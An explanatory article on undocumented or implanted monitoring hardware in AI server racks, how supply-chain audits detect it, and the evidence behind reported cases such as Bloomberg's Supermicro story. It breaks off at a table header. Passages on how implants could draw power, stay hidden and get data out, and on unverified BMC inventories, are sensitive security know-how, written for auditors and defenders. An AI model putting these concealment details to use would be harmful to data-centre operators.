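# Undocumented monitoring hardware in AI data-centre racks and how supply-chain audits detect it

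## What in an AI rack can monitor it, and what makes a component undocumented?

An AI server rack is a cabinet of computers for training or running large AI models. Its main parts are accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. In most racks these are graphics processing units (GPUs). The rack also contains dozens of smaller computers that measure temperatures, switch the power on and off and report faults. Many have their own network port. Operators depend on these smaller computers because a large site has far more machines than its staff could check by hand.

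A buyer might find a part in a rack that no parts list mentions, or a familiar part that sends data to an address nobody recognises. The explanation may be a forgotten maintenance feature, a mistake in the paperwork, or an implant, which is a hardware or firmware component that someone deliberately added and concealed. Nobody has publicly confirmed a covert network-monitoring implant in an AI rack, but buyers still check for tampering. To tell an implant from ordinary equipment, they need to know what a rack normally contains and what it normally sends.

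### The parts of one rack

NVIDIA's DGX GB200 is a good example because NVIDIA publishes its layout down to individual ports. *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists the rack's parts. Each rack has 18 compute trays, flat drawers that each hold four GPUs and two host processors, the general-purpose chips that run the operating system. Nine more trays hold switches for NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs, which lets all 72 GPUs work as a single machine. Eight shelves supply power. Each compute tray also has four ConnectX-7 network cards for traffic to other racks and two BlueField-3 network cards for storage and management traffic.

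The most important of these small computers here is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate processor on a server board. It has its own network port and its own firmware, the software stored inside a device that runs it below the operating system. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that administrators use the BMC to read temperature, power draw and fan speed, install firmware and change how the machine starts. They can also use it to operate the server's keyboard, screen and mouse remotely, and they can do some of this work even while the server is off. Because the BMC runs independently of the host's operating system, security software installed on that system usually does not cover it.

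A single rack built to NVIDIA's design has 71 of these controllers, one for each compute tray, BlueField card, switch tray and power shelf. A buyer whose asset register has one line per tray and per shelf would miss the 36 on the BlueField cards, even though nobody had hidden them.

| Part | What it measures or handles | Network port |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator (GPU) | Its own temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors; the model and data it is working on | None of its own; NVLink to the other GPUs |
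| Host processor | Whatever the operating system and its programs handle | Uses the tray's network cards |
| BMC | Temperature, power, fans, firmware; screen and keyboard | Yes, on the management network |
| ConnectX-7 card | The tray's traffic to other racks | Yes, on the accelerator network |
| BlueField-3 card | The tray's storage traffic and user-facing traffic | Yes, plus a separate management port |
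| NVLink switch tray | Traffic among the rack's GPUs | Three management ports |
| Optical transceiver | Its own temperature and light levels; all the traffic on one cable | Sits inside another device's port, normally with no network address |
| Power shelf | Voltage, current and power draw | Yes, on the management network |
| Cooling controller | Coolant temperature, flow and leaks | Often, sometimes on the building's own network |
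| Remote-console device | Screen output and keystrokes, or a text console | Yes; some models also have a mobile-phone modem |

Copper cable works over distances of up to three to five metres, and longer links need optical fibre, according to nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note on how outsiders could verify what an AI data centre is doing. A transceiver is the plug-in module at each end of a fibre that converts electrical signals to light and back. Cooling controllers and remote-console devices vary more between sites than the other components because the customer or building owner often supplies them, which also makes them easy to leave off the rack's parts list.

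Sockets that look the same can have different purposes. *Networking*, a chapter of NVIDIA's manual for the rack, lists the ports. Each NVLink switch tray has five RJ45 sockets, the type commonly used for Ethernet. Three carry Ethernet to the management network. The fourth is a serial connection for engineers and the fifth is for the leak detector, and NVIDIA leaves both unconnected. Each compute tray also has a spare Ethernet socket that should be empty. A cable in that socket is a discrepancy an inspector can see before examining any network traffic.

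### The four networks and their ways out

Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world "north-south" and traffic among the machines inside it "east-west". An AI rack usually connects to four networks, though their names vary and some sites merge two of them.

The user-facing network, which NVIDIA calls the in-band or tenant access network, carries users' prompts, the model's answers, training scripts and job-scheduling instructions. It is also the normal route to the internet. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, which describes the newer Rubin generation, this network connects the cluster to outside software registries, code repositories and data sources. The cluster's main uplink also carries the default route, which traffic takes when a device has no more specific route to its destination.

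The storage network moves training data and saved copies of the model between the compute trays and the disks. The accelerator network moves intermediate results between GPUs, over NVLink inside the rack and usually over InfiniBand, a fast alternative to Ethernet, between racks. Neither has its own uplink in NVIDIA's designs, but storage is less clearly separated than the accelerators. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a guide for cloud providers, has no separate storage network and describes storage as the main consumer of the tenant access network.

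The remaining path is the management network, which connects the BMCs, switches, power shelves and storage appliances. In the Rubin design, this network has a second, management-only uplink to the customer's own network. Whether a BMC can reach the internet from there depends on the customer's firewall and routing, which NVIDIA's diagrams cannot show. The GB200 rack has another possible path through its head node, the server from which administrators run the cluster. The head node connects to both the management network and an external network that reaches the internet "if allowed", so a badly configured head node could relay traffic from a BMC that has no route of its own.

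An auditor should check any claim that a management network is "isolated". NVIDIA describes the Rubin management network as physically and logically isolated, but elsewhere in the same document it describes storage, user-facing and management traffic as virtual networks that share physical equipment. Both descriptions may be true of different stretches of cable. However, virtual separation depends on switch settings, which somebody can change without touching a wire.

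As nacicankaya points out, AI data centres have no standard network design, so a plan based on one site may be wrong for the next. At every site, though, data that leaves by cable must cross the edge of the facility on one of a small number of uplinks. A device with its own radio can send data out without using them.

### What ordinary monitoring sends

An AI rack produces a great deal of telemetry, the measurements a machine produces about itself, and much of it never leaves the building. For example, NVSM, NVIDIA's health-monitoring software for its DGX servers, raises an alert when a fan falls below its set speed, a power supply fails or goes missing, a processor overheats or a disk nears 90 per cent full. By default, it records the alert and e-mails the staff who have registered for it (NVIDIA, 2026).

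GPU readings are more detailed. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent for the company's fleet-monitoring service collects and explains why it collects each item. The agent records clock speeds, the time a chip spent running slowly because it was too hot, the memory in use and the number of memory errors. It counts errors that the hardware corrected separately from those it could only detect, because a GPU with a long history of errors may need to be retired. The agent also records the machine's name, its private and public internet addresses, the versions of its operating system and drivers, and the serial number of each GPU and disk. NVIDIA uses the GPU serial number for warranty claims and the public address to trace outside access. Someone who found the same data in captured traffic, without NVIDIA's explanation, might well mistake its collection for reconnaissance.

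Some documented functions open outbound connections, from a device inside the data centre to an address outside it. One is NVSM's optional "Call Home" feature, which NVIDIA supplies switched off and which works only after the customer registers the machine. If the operator has turned it on and a critical alert arises, the server makes an encrypted web connection to NVIDIA's support service, uploads the alert, the system logs and its serial number, and opens a support ticket. Call Home sends alerts when a fault occurs or clears, and gathers them into batches, by default every ten minutes. In a network log, this traffic could resemble the beacons that spyware often uses, which are short messages sent to an outside address at regular intervals. Sites without internet access can use an offline mode, which saves the same material to a local directory for staff to pass on by hand.

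A healthy AI rack has many innocent reasons to contact the outside world, including routine software downloads. An unexplained connection is far more likely to be maintenance traffic that nobody has matched to the manual describing it than the work of a spy. But an implant's designer could read the same manuals and imitate that traffic.

### Three findings that audits confuse

In the strict sense, a component is undocumented if the buyer's parts list, manuals and asset register do not mention it or one of its functions. This definition does not depend on intent, so it covers every implant but also components that the manufacturer knew about and simply failed to mention to the buyer. In practice, people apply the word to three quite different discoveries.

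One kind of undocumented component is an extra physical part that nobody listed, such as an additional chip on a circuit board or a small box on a cable. It may be there for an ordinary reason. For example, a factory may have substituted one component for another, or an installer may have left a console device behind after commissioning. Because the part is a physical object missing from the records, an inspector with a complete parts list and enough time can in principle find it.

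A listed part with an unlisted function is harder to find because the part matches the inventory. A BMC, for example, can be in the right place with the right part number but have an undocumented function in its firmware. Such functions do occur without sabotage. When NVIDIA's security researchers analysed a widely used BMC firmware from American Megatrends, they found an undocumented programming interface that let a logged-in user read and alter the controller's memory. Finding such a function requires examining the firmware or detecting the function in use, because counting chips would not reveal it.

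Some telemetry is documented but unnoticed by the operator, so it is undocumented only in a loose sense. DCGM Exporter, a standard NVIDIA tool, publishes GPU readings at a web address so that an operator's monitoring software can collect them. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at the company Lava ran four scans between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers where anyone on the internet could read that address without a password. The servers, which belonged to nearly 300 organisations, exposed the model, unique identifier, temperature and workload of more than 12,000 GPUs. At one cloud provider, Voltage Park, customers had installed all 71 of the exposed copies themselves, so the provider would have had no reason to list them in its own hardware records.

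The exporter only responds to requests, so an auditor who searched only for connections opened from inside would miss it. Call Home opens connections itself and would appear in that search. With either tool, the remedy is to read the manual and check the settings, and accusing the supplier would be a mistake. A documented function that is off by default but found running is harder to resolve, because the manual explains what it does, but only the operator's own change records can show who switched it on.

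### What a supply-chain audit is

A supply-chain audit checks whether hardware is what its maker claims and whether anyone altered it on the way to the buyer or afterwards. The dangers it addresses include counterfeiting, theft, tampering and the insertion of unexpected parts, which *NIST Special Publication 1800-34A* (Scarfone, 2022) lists for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST defines a device as having integrity if it is genuine and its owner expected and authorised every change to it. It defines provenance as the device's history from manufacture to ownership, including changes to the parts inside. NIST also remarks that buyers typically accept both qualities without a technical check. *The Root of Supply Chain Security*, published by Eclypsium, which sells such checks, quotes the definitions and the remark.

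Several parties share the job at different times. An outside laboratory may review a product first, while it is still being designed. According to Microsoft, data-centre operators began hiring specialists to review manufacturers' firmware, but the results usually stayed with the operator who had commissioned the review. Microsoft and Google therefore helped the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body for data-centre hardware, set up a shared scheme called S.A.F.E. According to *The OCP Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) Program*, the scheme covers the updatable software inside processors, GPUs, network controllers and storage devices.

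S.A.F.E. began in 2023, with approved reviewers and public reports but deliberately no pass mark. A companion set of requirements, S.O.L.I.D., followed in January 2026 and sets out what each type of device should do, such as refuse to install older firmware. This account comes from Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which also promotes a commercial review service. A S.A.F.E. review covers a product and a release of its firmware, so it can't show whether somebody opened a particular unit in a warehouse.

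*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), the main volume of the NIST guide, divides checks on an individual unit into three stages. At the factory, the manufacturer creates a record of the device's components that others can verify. The buyer compares the delivered machine with that record before accepting it, and the operator repeats the comparison while the machine is in service. The US National Security Agency also advises government departments to test computers before acceptance, according to SoS-VO's *NSA Releases Guidance on Acceptance Testing for Supply Chain Risk Management*.

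The integrator, which assembles trays, cables, power shelves and cooling into the finished cabinet, matters more for an AI rack than for a laptop. It has to supply its own record of the parts it adds, because the tray manufacturer's record cannot cover them. A technician who later swaps a tray during a repair also makes the accepted record out of date.

Diamond and colleagues showed that the method can work on real equipment, using tools from Dell, HP, Intel and others. But they tested it on laptops, general-purpose servers and disk drives, and some of the software was a proof of concept that nobody yet sold. An AI rack has 72 GPUs and 71 management controllers, so it has many more parts to match against a record than any of those machines.

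## Has such hardware ever been found in servers?

Since 2018, reporters and security researchers have described several hidden components in servers or in equipment attached to them, but none is a confirmed network monitor in an AI rack. The most famous and most disputed case is Bloomberg's report that Chinese agents had planted spy chips on server boards. Nobody has publicly shown one of these chips. There is better evidence for location trackers in shipments of AI servers and an unlisted microphone in a cheap remote-console device, but nobody has shown that either monitored network traffic.

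### Bloomberg's Supermicro story

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published "The Big Hack", an investigation into Supermicro, a server-board maker in San Jose, California. "The Big Hack" reported that the Chinese military had slipped chips onto Supermicro motherboards during manufacture in China and disguised them as another kind of component, according to Meyer's *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (2018). Each chip was supposedly the size of a grain of rice and carried code that opened a backdoor, a hidden way into the server. Bloomberg said almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon. It cited 17 unnamed sources, including three people at Apple and four US officials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US and UK Governments Back Denial of Supermicro Story*.

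If the story were true, it would be a rare public account of companies catching an implant in working servers. In the version given in MacRumors' *NSA Senior Advisor Latest to Question Report* (2018), Apple's staff supposedly found the chips around May 2015, after they noticed odd network activity and firmware problems. Jordan Robertson, one of the reporters, gave a slightly different version on television, in which a random spot check of some problematic servers led to the discovery. Amazon's discovery supposedly began with its 2015 purchase of Elemental, whose equipment contained Supermicro boards. Bloomberg reported that Amazon then audited its whole network and found more of the chips in a Beijing data centre.

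The attack was at least technically possible. In CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*, Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, pointed out that the alleged chip worked through the baseboard management controller (BMC), which loads some of its data from a separate memory chip. A rogue chip with only two connections could mask that memory's contents and feed the controller its own code instead.

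Getting data out afterwards would have been harder. The hardware site ServeTheHome argued in *Yossi Appleboum on How Bloomberg is Positioning His Research Against Supermicro* that a competent large organisation does not let traffic from its BMCs leave the management network. An implant behind a firewall that blocks this traffic might still be detected when it tried to connect, which would fit the "odd network activity" at Apple, but it could not directly send out the data it had collected.

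### What the companies and agencies replied

In an unusually specific denial, Apple (2018) stated that it had never found malicious chips, altered hardware or deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server, and had never contacted the FBI about such an incident. It also said that Topsy, a business it owned, had kept its data on about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not the 7,000 Bloomberg had reported, and that its voice assistant Siri had never run on Supermicro machines. Apple added that it was not under a gag order, which would have been the obvious explanation for its denial if Bloomberg was right.

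Apple's best guess was that the reporters had confused their story with a 2016 incident, when its staff found an infected driver (software that lets the operating system control a device) on a single Supermicro server in a laboratory. Apple concluded that the infection was accidental. George Stathakopoulos, its head of information security, separately told Congress that the company had found no sign of the outbound traffic the story described. Tim Cook, the chief executive, said staff had searched emails and data-centre, financial and shipping records, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Apple, AWS CEOs Say Bloomberg Should Retract the Spy Chip Story*.

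Amazon's cloud division also disputed Bloomberg's story. Steve Schmidt, its chief information security officer, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security assessment before buying Elemental. He said the assessors had recommended some repairs but identified no modified chips, and that Bloomberg had never seen their report and would not share details of any other. He also denied that Amazon had sold its Beijing equipment to get rid of tainted servers, writing that its Chinese partner had run those data centres from the start and that new Chinese rules had forced the transfer of assets.

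Apple's and Amazon's denials are stronger evidence than a bare denial, which proves little because companies have good reasons to deny a breach. Both gave counts, dates and the number of audits, any of which a single leaked document could have disproved. Bloomberg stood by its story and sources but produced no such document.

Government officials mostly sided with the companies. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies, which means only that neither agency had information to the contrary. Kirstjen Nielsen, the head of DHS, went a little further and told senators that her department had no evidence to support the article. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, had seen no evidence either, but he told CyberScoop that his office was "not taking anything for granted", as HSToday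 reported.

Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency (NSA) made the most informative statement, because he had searched for evidence himself. He said he had "pretty great access" and still could not find a lead on the government side. Companies had searched their own networks under pressure from their boards, and "nobody's found anything", he said in CyberScoop's *NSA official*. He asked anyone with knowledge of the tampering to come forward.

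Supermicro later listed Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, among the officials who had rebutted the story, because he had told senators to "be careful what you read". This overstates his testimony, which isn't evidence for either side. According to Data Center Knowledge's *NSA Cyber Official Asks for First-Hand Accounts of Chip Hacking*, Wray cited the FBI's practice of neither confirming nor denying investigations and added that nobody should read his comment as implying that one existed.

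Bloomberg answered the official denials by citing sources who said that the FBI's cyber and counterintelligence teams were running the investigation, that those teams told few outsiders about such cases, and that DHS might not have taken part. That secrecy could explain why DHS knew nothing. It is a weaker explanation for the denials by the director of national intelligence and Joyce, who would have been more likely to hear of the investigation.

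### The outside investigation and the missing chip

Supermicro hired an outside firm to test its boards and announced the result in December 2018. The firm examined the type of motherboard that Bloomberg had depicted, boards that the companies in the article had bought, and newer models. Supermicro (2018) told its customers that the firm had found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware". A person familiar with the work told Reuters that the firm was Nardello & Co. Menn reported in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (2018) that the investigators also checked software and design files and found no unauthorised components and no signals being sent out.

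Supermicro paid for an investigation that found no malicious chips in a sample of its boards. This is evidence against widespread tampering, but weaker evidence against a small, targeted operation, because a sample can easily miss a few altered boards. Supermicro also didn't own the servers in which Apple and Amazon supposedly found chips, so it could not test them. Customers could ask for more detail on the findings, but the public received only a letter.

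Nobody has publicly produced the chip described in Bloomberg's story, or even a photograph of one taken from a server. The security writer Bruce Schneier thought the attack plausible but did not believe the story. He wrote in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) that if someone had really put malicious chips on motherboards in bulk, a photo would already have surfaced. He added that there are easier and less obvious ways to put a backdoor into network equipment.

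Besides a photograph, it could have helped to publish the internet addresses that the implants had contacted, which one ServeTheHome reader suggested so that other companies could set traps for them. Any company that kept old network logs could then have searched them for those addresses and checked the story for itself within days.

### Bloomberg's second attempt

Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with a longer history of alleged tampering that described three incidents, according to Vumetric's *Supermicro spy chips, the sequel* (2021). In the one most like a hidden network monitor, the US Defense Department supposedly discovered in 2010 that thousands of its computers were sending military network data to China. The cause was code hidden in the chips that start up a server. Another incident involved Intel in 2014, and the FBI reportedly opened an investigation in 2012.

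DatacenterDynamics attributed the Pentagon case to "secret chips" on the motherboards, while Vumetric attributed it to hidden code in the chips that start the server. The difference matters because a parts count could reveal an added chip but not altered startup code.

The NSA told Bloomberg that it could not confirm that the incident or the response to it had ever happened. Supermicro (2021) published that reply and said no government agency, partner or customer had ever contacted it about such investigations. It added that several of the agencies supposedly investigating its products were still using them.

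Supermicro did concede that an Intel employee had once raised a question it could not verify, that it had taken precautions, and that it had replaced the update website Bloomberg mentioned with an encrypted one. In 2019 it had also admitted that intruders had been getting into its network between 2011 and 2018, an episode recorded in *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, an entry by the NATO-linked cyber-defence centre CCDCOE. Supermicro said the intrusions had not affected its products. An intruder in a server maker's network might try to tamper with firmware, so the admission makes the allegation slightly more plausible, but it does not show that anyone tampered with it.

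The second article did not convince the sceptics. Bloomberg added detail on the alleged secret investigations but left their outcome unclear, and mentioned Apple and Amazon only to say they had called for a retraction. Matt Tait, a security researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, objected that such blunt and numerous denials required something better than "third- and fourth-hand sourcing". Hackett, who quoted Tait in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* (2021), also noted that a named source had disavowed the original article. Bloomberg has not retracted either story.

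### A modified network socket at a telecom company

Five days after "The Big Hack", Bloomberg reported another Supermicro case, this time with a named witness. Yossi Appleboum had worked in Israeli army intelligence and was co-chief executive of Sepio Systems, a Maryland firm that looks for rogue hardware. A large US telecommunications company had hired Sepio to scan several data centres. The Los Angeles Times carried the report.

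Appleboum's account resembles a normal audit. Sepio's software detected unusual communications from one Supermicro server. On the network, the server looked like two devices communicating in different ways, but all the traffic appeared to come from one trusted machine, so the security filters let it through. Appleboum then went with the company's technicians to inspect the server. He said they found an implant built into the Ethernet connector, the socket for a network cable. The connector had metal sides where he expected plastic, and he thought the metal was there to carry heat away from a chip inside.

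The telecom company removed the server in August 2018, and Sepio lost access to it. Appleboum described the hidden chip as a kind of miniature computer, but his team could not analyse it, so his description must be based on the connector's appearance and the server's traffic. The technicians could not tell what data had been passing through the server. If the company ever had the chip examined, it has not published the result.

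Appleboum gave Bloomberg documents and analysis to support his account. Three experts who had studied foreign implants for the US Defense Department told Bloomberg that Sepio's detection method was sound, but none of them is reported to have handled the connector. Bloomberg withheld the telecom company's name because of a confidentiality agreement. AT&T and Verizon said they were not affected, Sprint said it had no Supermicro equipment in its network, and T-Mobile did not answer. Supermicro said it knew of no unauthorised components and that no customer had told it of any. Norway's security authority had been aware of "an issue" with Supermicro products since June but could not confirm Bloomberg's details.

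The place where the connector was altered is less certain than the first report suggested. Appleboum concluded from his inspection that it was altered at the factory, and he said Western intelligence contacts had traced the work to a subcontractor in Guangzhou, which is hearsay. In a telephone interview with ServeTheHome after the report appeared, he complained that Bloomberg had singled out Supermicro, which he thought was innocent. He said he had seen similar manipulation in other vendors' equipment, including network switches, and his "educated guess" was that most of it happened after manufacture, when it is easier to do and harder to trace.

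Several sceptical ServeTheHome readers asked why Appleboum had no photographs or X-rays if he had seen so many implants. One pointed out that network sockets commonly have metal shells to shield against interference, and another that the sockets carry no power supply for a hidden chip. These comments are anonymous, but the objection about metal shells is fair, because metal sides would be a poor sign of tampering unless the inspector had a clean unit of the same model for comparison. Sepio also has a commercial interest, since such a discovery would advertise the service it sells. None of this shows that Appleboum was wrong, but his account, the most detailed public description of a network implant in a server, rests almost entirely on his word.

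### Location trackers in shipments of AI servers

The case closest to AI racks involves American law enforcement. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought were likely to reach China in breach of US export restrictions. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice. Five others in the AI server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments of servers from makers such as Dell and Supermicro, containing NVIDIA and AMD chips. The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reproduces the report.

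Most of the trackers were in the packaging, but some were inside the servers. Two of the supply-chain sources described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips that had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones hidden in the packaging and others inside the servers. A third person had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers, and said some of the larger ones were about the size of a smartphone.

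All of these people were anonymous. Court documents give their accounts some indirect support. An affidavit in a US smuggling case that month quotes a message in which one alleged conspirator told another to look carefully for a tracker on servers that contained NVIDIA's H200 chips. The message shows that smugglers expected trackers, but not that they found one. The practice dates back to at least 1985, when US customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracking device in it, according to a court decision that Reuters reviewed.

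The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment on the report, and the Commerce Department did not respond. Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments, and Supermicro would not discuss the matter. NVIDIA said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). NVIDIA's statement does not contradict the report, because agents can add a tracker to a finished server without telling its maker. Reuters could not establish how often trackers had been added, and its supply-chain sources did not know who had installed them or where along the route.

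A tracker concealed inside a server is a hardware implant, and if the sources are right, somebody had enough access to AI servers in transit to open them and put trackers inside. The trackers reported a shipment's location, but no source described one that was connected to the server's network, read anything passing through it, or was in a running rack. Two China-based resellers said they regularly inspected diverted servers for trackers, and resellers in Asia remove the trackers before sending the machines on, according to Heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. China has separately alleged that NVIDIA's chips themselves contain backdoors, which NVIDIA denies.

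### The microphone in the NanoKVM

The physical evidence is far better for the NanoKVM, a small remote-console device made by the Chinese company Sipeed that costs between €30 and €60. It plugs into a computer's video and USB ports and lets someone operate the computer from a web browser. This external device does much of what a built-in BMC does, which makes it attractive for machines without one.

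Telefoncek.si's *How I discovered a hidden microphone on a Chinese NanoKVM* (February 2025) reports a Slovenian blogger's security check of a NanoKVM the blogger had bought. The device contained a microphone, about two millimetres by one, that the official documentation did not clearly mention. Recording software was already installed. The blogger logged in, ran two standard commands and got a sound file of surprisingly good quality. Early units came with remote login switched on and a preset password, so an outsider who could reach the device over the network might have done the same. The manufacturer, Sipeed, fixed the password problem fairly quickly after the blogger reported it.

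The device also made connections that a network audit would have flagged. By default it used Chinese DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, and changing them was complicated. It contacted Sipeed's servers in China for updates and for one piece of software whose code the company had not yet released. It did not check that the updates were intact. The blogger also found tcpdump, a program that captures network traffic, and aircrack, which tests the security of wireless networks. Developers use both for debugging. Tcpdump is more relevant to network monitoring than the microphone is, but the blogger did not report seeing the device run it.

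Nearly all of this has an innocent explanation, which the blogger favoured, blaming "extreme negligence and rushed development" rather than malice. Ullrich, of the training organisation SANS, reached a similar view in *Risks of OOB Access via IP KVM Devices* (2026). Sipeed builds other products, such as camera systems, around the same circuit board, which would explain why a remote-control device has a microphone. Ullrich confirmed that the NanoKVM sends some information about its status to China when it asks for updates, but said this was not unusual and that insecure updates were sadly common in consumer devices. Sipeed says it concealed nothing.

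A buyer with only the NanoKVM's manual would not know about the microphone, so in that sense it is undocumented, but there is no good evidence that it is an implant. An operator who found a NanoKVM plugged into a server would still have reason to worry, because whatever Sipeed intended, the device has access to the screen and every keystroke that passes through it.

### How strong is each case?

The cases differ most in who has been able to look at the hardware. The table puts the strongest physical evidence first.

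| Case | Grade of evidence | What is public | Did it monitor network traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoKVM microphone (2025) | Specimen open to several parties | A teardown that any buyer can repeat | It had a suitable program; nobody has shown that it used it |
| Infected driver on an Apple laboratory server (2016) | Specimen examined by one party | Apple's own statement | Unknown; it was software, and Apple judged it accidental |
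| Network socket at a US telecom company (2018) | Named witness | Appleboum's account; he also gave documents to Bloomberg | Allegedly |
| Trackers in AI server shipments (2025) | Unnamed sources | Reuters' interviews and an indirect court document | No; they reported location |
| Supermicro spy chips (2018) | Unnamed sources | Bloomberg's reporting, which the named companies deny | Allegedly |
| Pentagon servers (2010, reported in 2021) | Unnamed sources, many of them second-hand | Bloomberg's reporting, which the NSA could not confirm | Allegedly |

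The infected driver is included because it is the only thing anyone has admitted on the record to finding on a Supermicro server in the dispute. The NanoKVM's grade applies to the existence of the microphone, which the blogger documented and Ullrich accepted.

These grades measure how well an outsider could check a claim, and a claim that is hard to check may still be true. The reports of trackers and of Supermicro chips both rest on unnamed sources, but the tracker reports are much easier to believe. People on both sides of the smuggling business described the trackers, US agents have used the same method for decades, and the agencies involved did not deny it. The companies that supposedly found the Supermicro chips say they found nothing, and a wide search by people with strong reasons to look also found none. Appleboum's report of a connector falls between the two. As an expert, he risked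 his reputation by making the claim under his own name, but he had a product to sell, and the client took the connector, the one object that could have settled the question.

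## How could an unlisted component get into a rack?

Many companies handle an AI server over its life. One designs the board, another makes it, and others assemble the rack, ship it and replace failed parts. Any of them could add or change a component, by mistake or on purpose. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) describes how suppliers, board makers and integrators each control part of a device's life, and none of them sees the whole. The paper covers microcontrollers, which are small computers on a single chip, but an AI rack has the same problem with many more suppliers.

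### From design to repair

At the design stage, engineers draw the circuit, choose the parts and often buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. Someone with access to the design files could add a part that the factory would fit to every board. Comparing a finished board with its drawings would not expose this, because the part would be on the drawings. The evidence would be in the design history, such as a revision that nobody requested or a part whose purpose no engineer can explain.

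Thummala and colleagues consider chip design and manufacture the most plausible stages for inserting a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden inside a chip. Such a circuit can stay inactive during ordinary tests and activate only under rare conditions. Laboratories can look for one by X-raying the chip or taking it apart, but this takes days to weeks per device and sometimes destroys it, so they examine only small samples.

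Boards are easier to alter than chips. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020) notes that engineers consider it infeasible to add a circuit to a finished chip, whereas anyone with access to a finished board can solder a new component onto it. The assembly plant's staff and subcontractors have the best opportunity, but some opportunity remains after the board leaves the plant. A board with an added part should differ from its design file and may have untidy solder. Counterfeit chips can also arrive among the ordinary parts. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that they have been entering global distribution channels.

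Technicians then load the firmware. Thummala and colleagues think unauthorised firmware is most likely to enter at this stage or during later repair and refurbishment, because reprogramming is a normal part of the work. The only trace may be a difference between the stored code and the maker's release.

The integrator then assembles the rack. The think tank IAPS warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. If the integrator kept a detailed build record, an extra cable or occupied port should conflict with it.

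During shipping, drivers, warehouse workers and customs officers handle the rack. This stage is poorly guarded. Thieves have stolen more than $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit since June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. They have broken into accounts, rammed vehicles and faked GPS signals. These thefts show that a spy could also divert a truck, although tampering with a server is different from stealing it. A diverted shipment that does arrive may have broken seals, marks on its screws or unexplained hours in its tracking record.

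Electricians, cable installers and the supplier's engineers may all work on the rack at the site, and any of them could plug something in. Visitor logs and dated photographs of the cabling can narrow down when an object appeared. Repairs continue for years, and replacement parts arrive outside the original order. Their history is often harder to trace than that of the original parts. A serial number that matches no repair ticket is an obvious warning sign.

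A change at the design stage could reach thousands of customers, any of whom might find it, while a change in transit or on site reaches one chosen buyer. In The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls factory tampering "highly risky for the attacker" and says less risky alternatives exist. A buyer with good reason to fear a targeted operation should therefore pay particular attention to what happens after the server leaves the factory.

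### What every hidden component needs

A component that monitors a rack and reports the data it collects needs power, access to a signal, a way to get that data out, and concealment. An auditor can look for signs of each.

Every working circuit draws current from the board, a cable or its own battery. An AI rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, so the meters in its power shelves would not detect a chip that uses one watt. Measurements on a single board are more sensitive. The network of copper and components that distributes power on a board gives it a characteristic electrical response, and adding, removing or replacing a part on that network changes the response. Testers usually compare the response with that of a trusted board, which is hard to obtain. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) describes a way to estimate the expected response from the design files instead.

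A monitoring component needs a signal, which it can get only from the connections it touches or the emissions it can pick up nearby. A chip on a fan's control wire, for example, can collect data only about the fan. An auditor with limited time can therefore start where valuable data passes, such as network ports, the BMC and the internal management bus that connects the BMC to network cards, power supplies and GPUs. Security researcher HD Moore, a co-founder of the network-scanning company runZero, examined this bus and reports in *Lights Out* (2026) that the BMC requests a description from each part and does not check it. An inventory downloaded from the BMC may therefore contain false descriptions.

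A hidden device's data can leave over a network or by radio, or somebody can come back and collect the device. IAPS lists the main networks, the management networks and covert channels as possible routes for stolen AI models. Data sent over the main or management networks should leave traffic records. A device that only stores data leaves none, but somebody has to visit the rack to collect it.

To stay hidden, an unlisted component has to look ordinary, fit inside something ordinary or sit where nobody looks. This is easier than it sounds because servers have so many parts. Joe FitzPatrick, who trains hardware-security specialists, told The Intercept that a modern server has dozens of components with firmware and hundreds of active components. In his view, only destructive testing against a known good reference could truly confirm that a server is clean, and defining that reference is "difficult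 to impossible".

A monitoring device that copies more traffic is harder to hide because it needs faster electronics, which draw more power, give off more heat and take up more space. If it also sends out everything it copies, it creates a large flow of traffic. A spy can reduce all of this by collecting less, so the hardest device to find is probably one that collects very little or reports very rarely.

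### The kinds of component compared

The table applies the same tests to five kinds of component.

| Component | Power | What it can reach | Way out | What could expose it |
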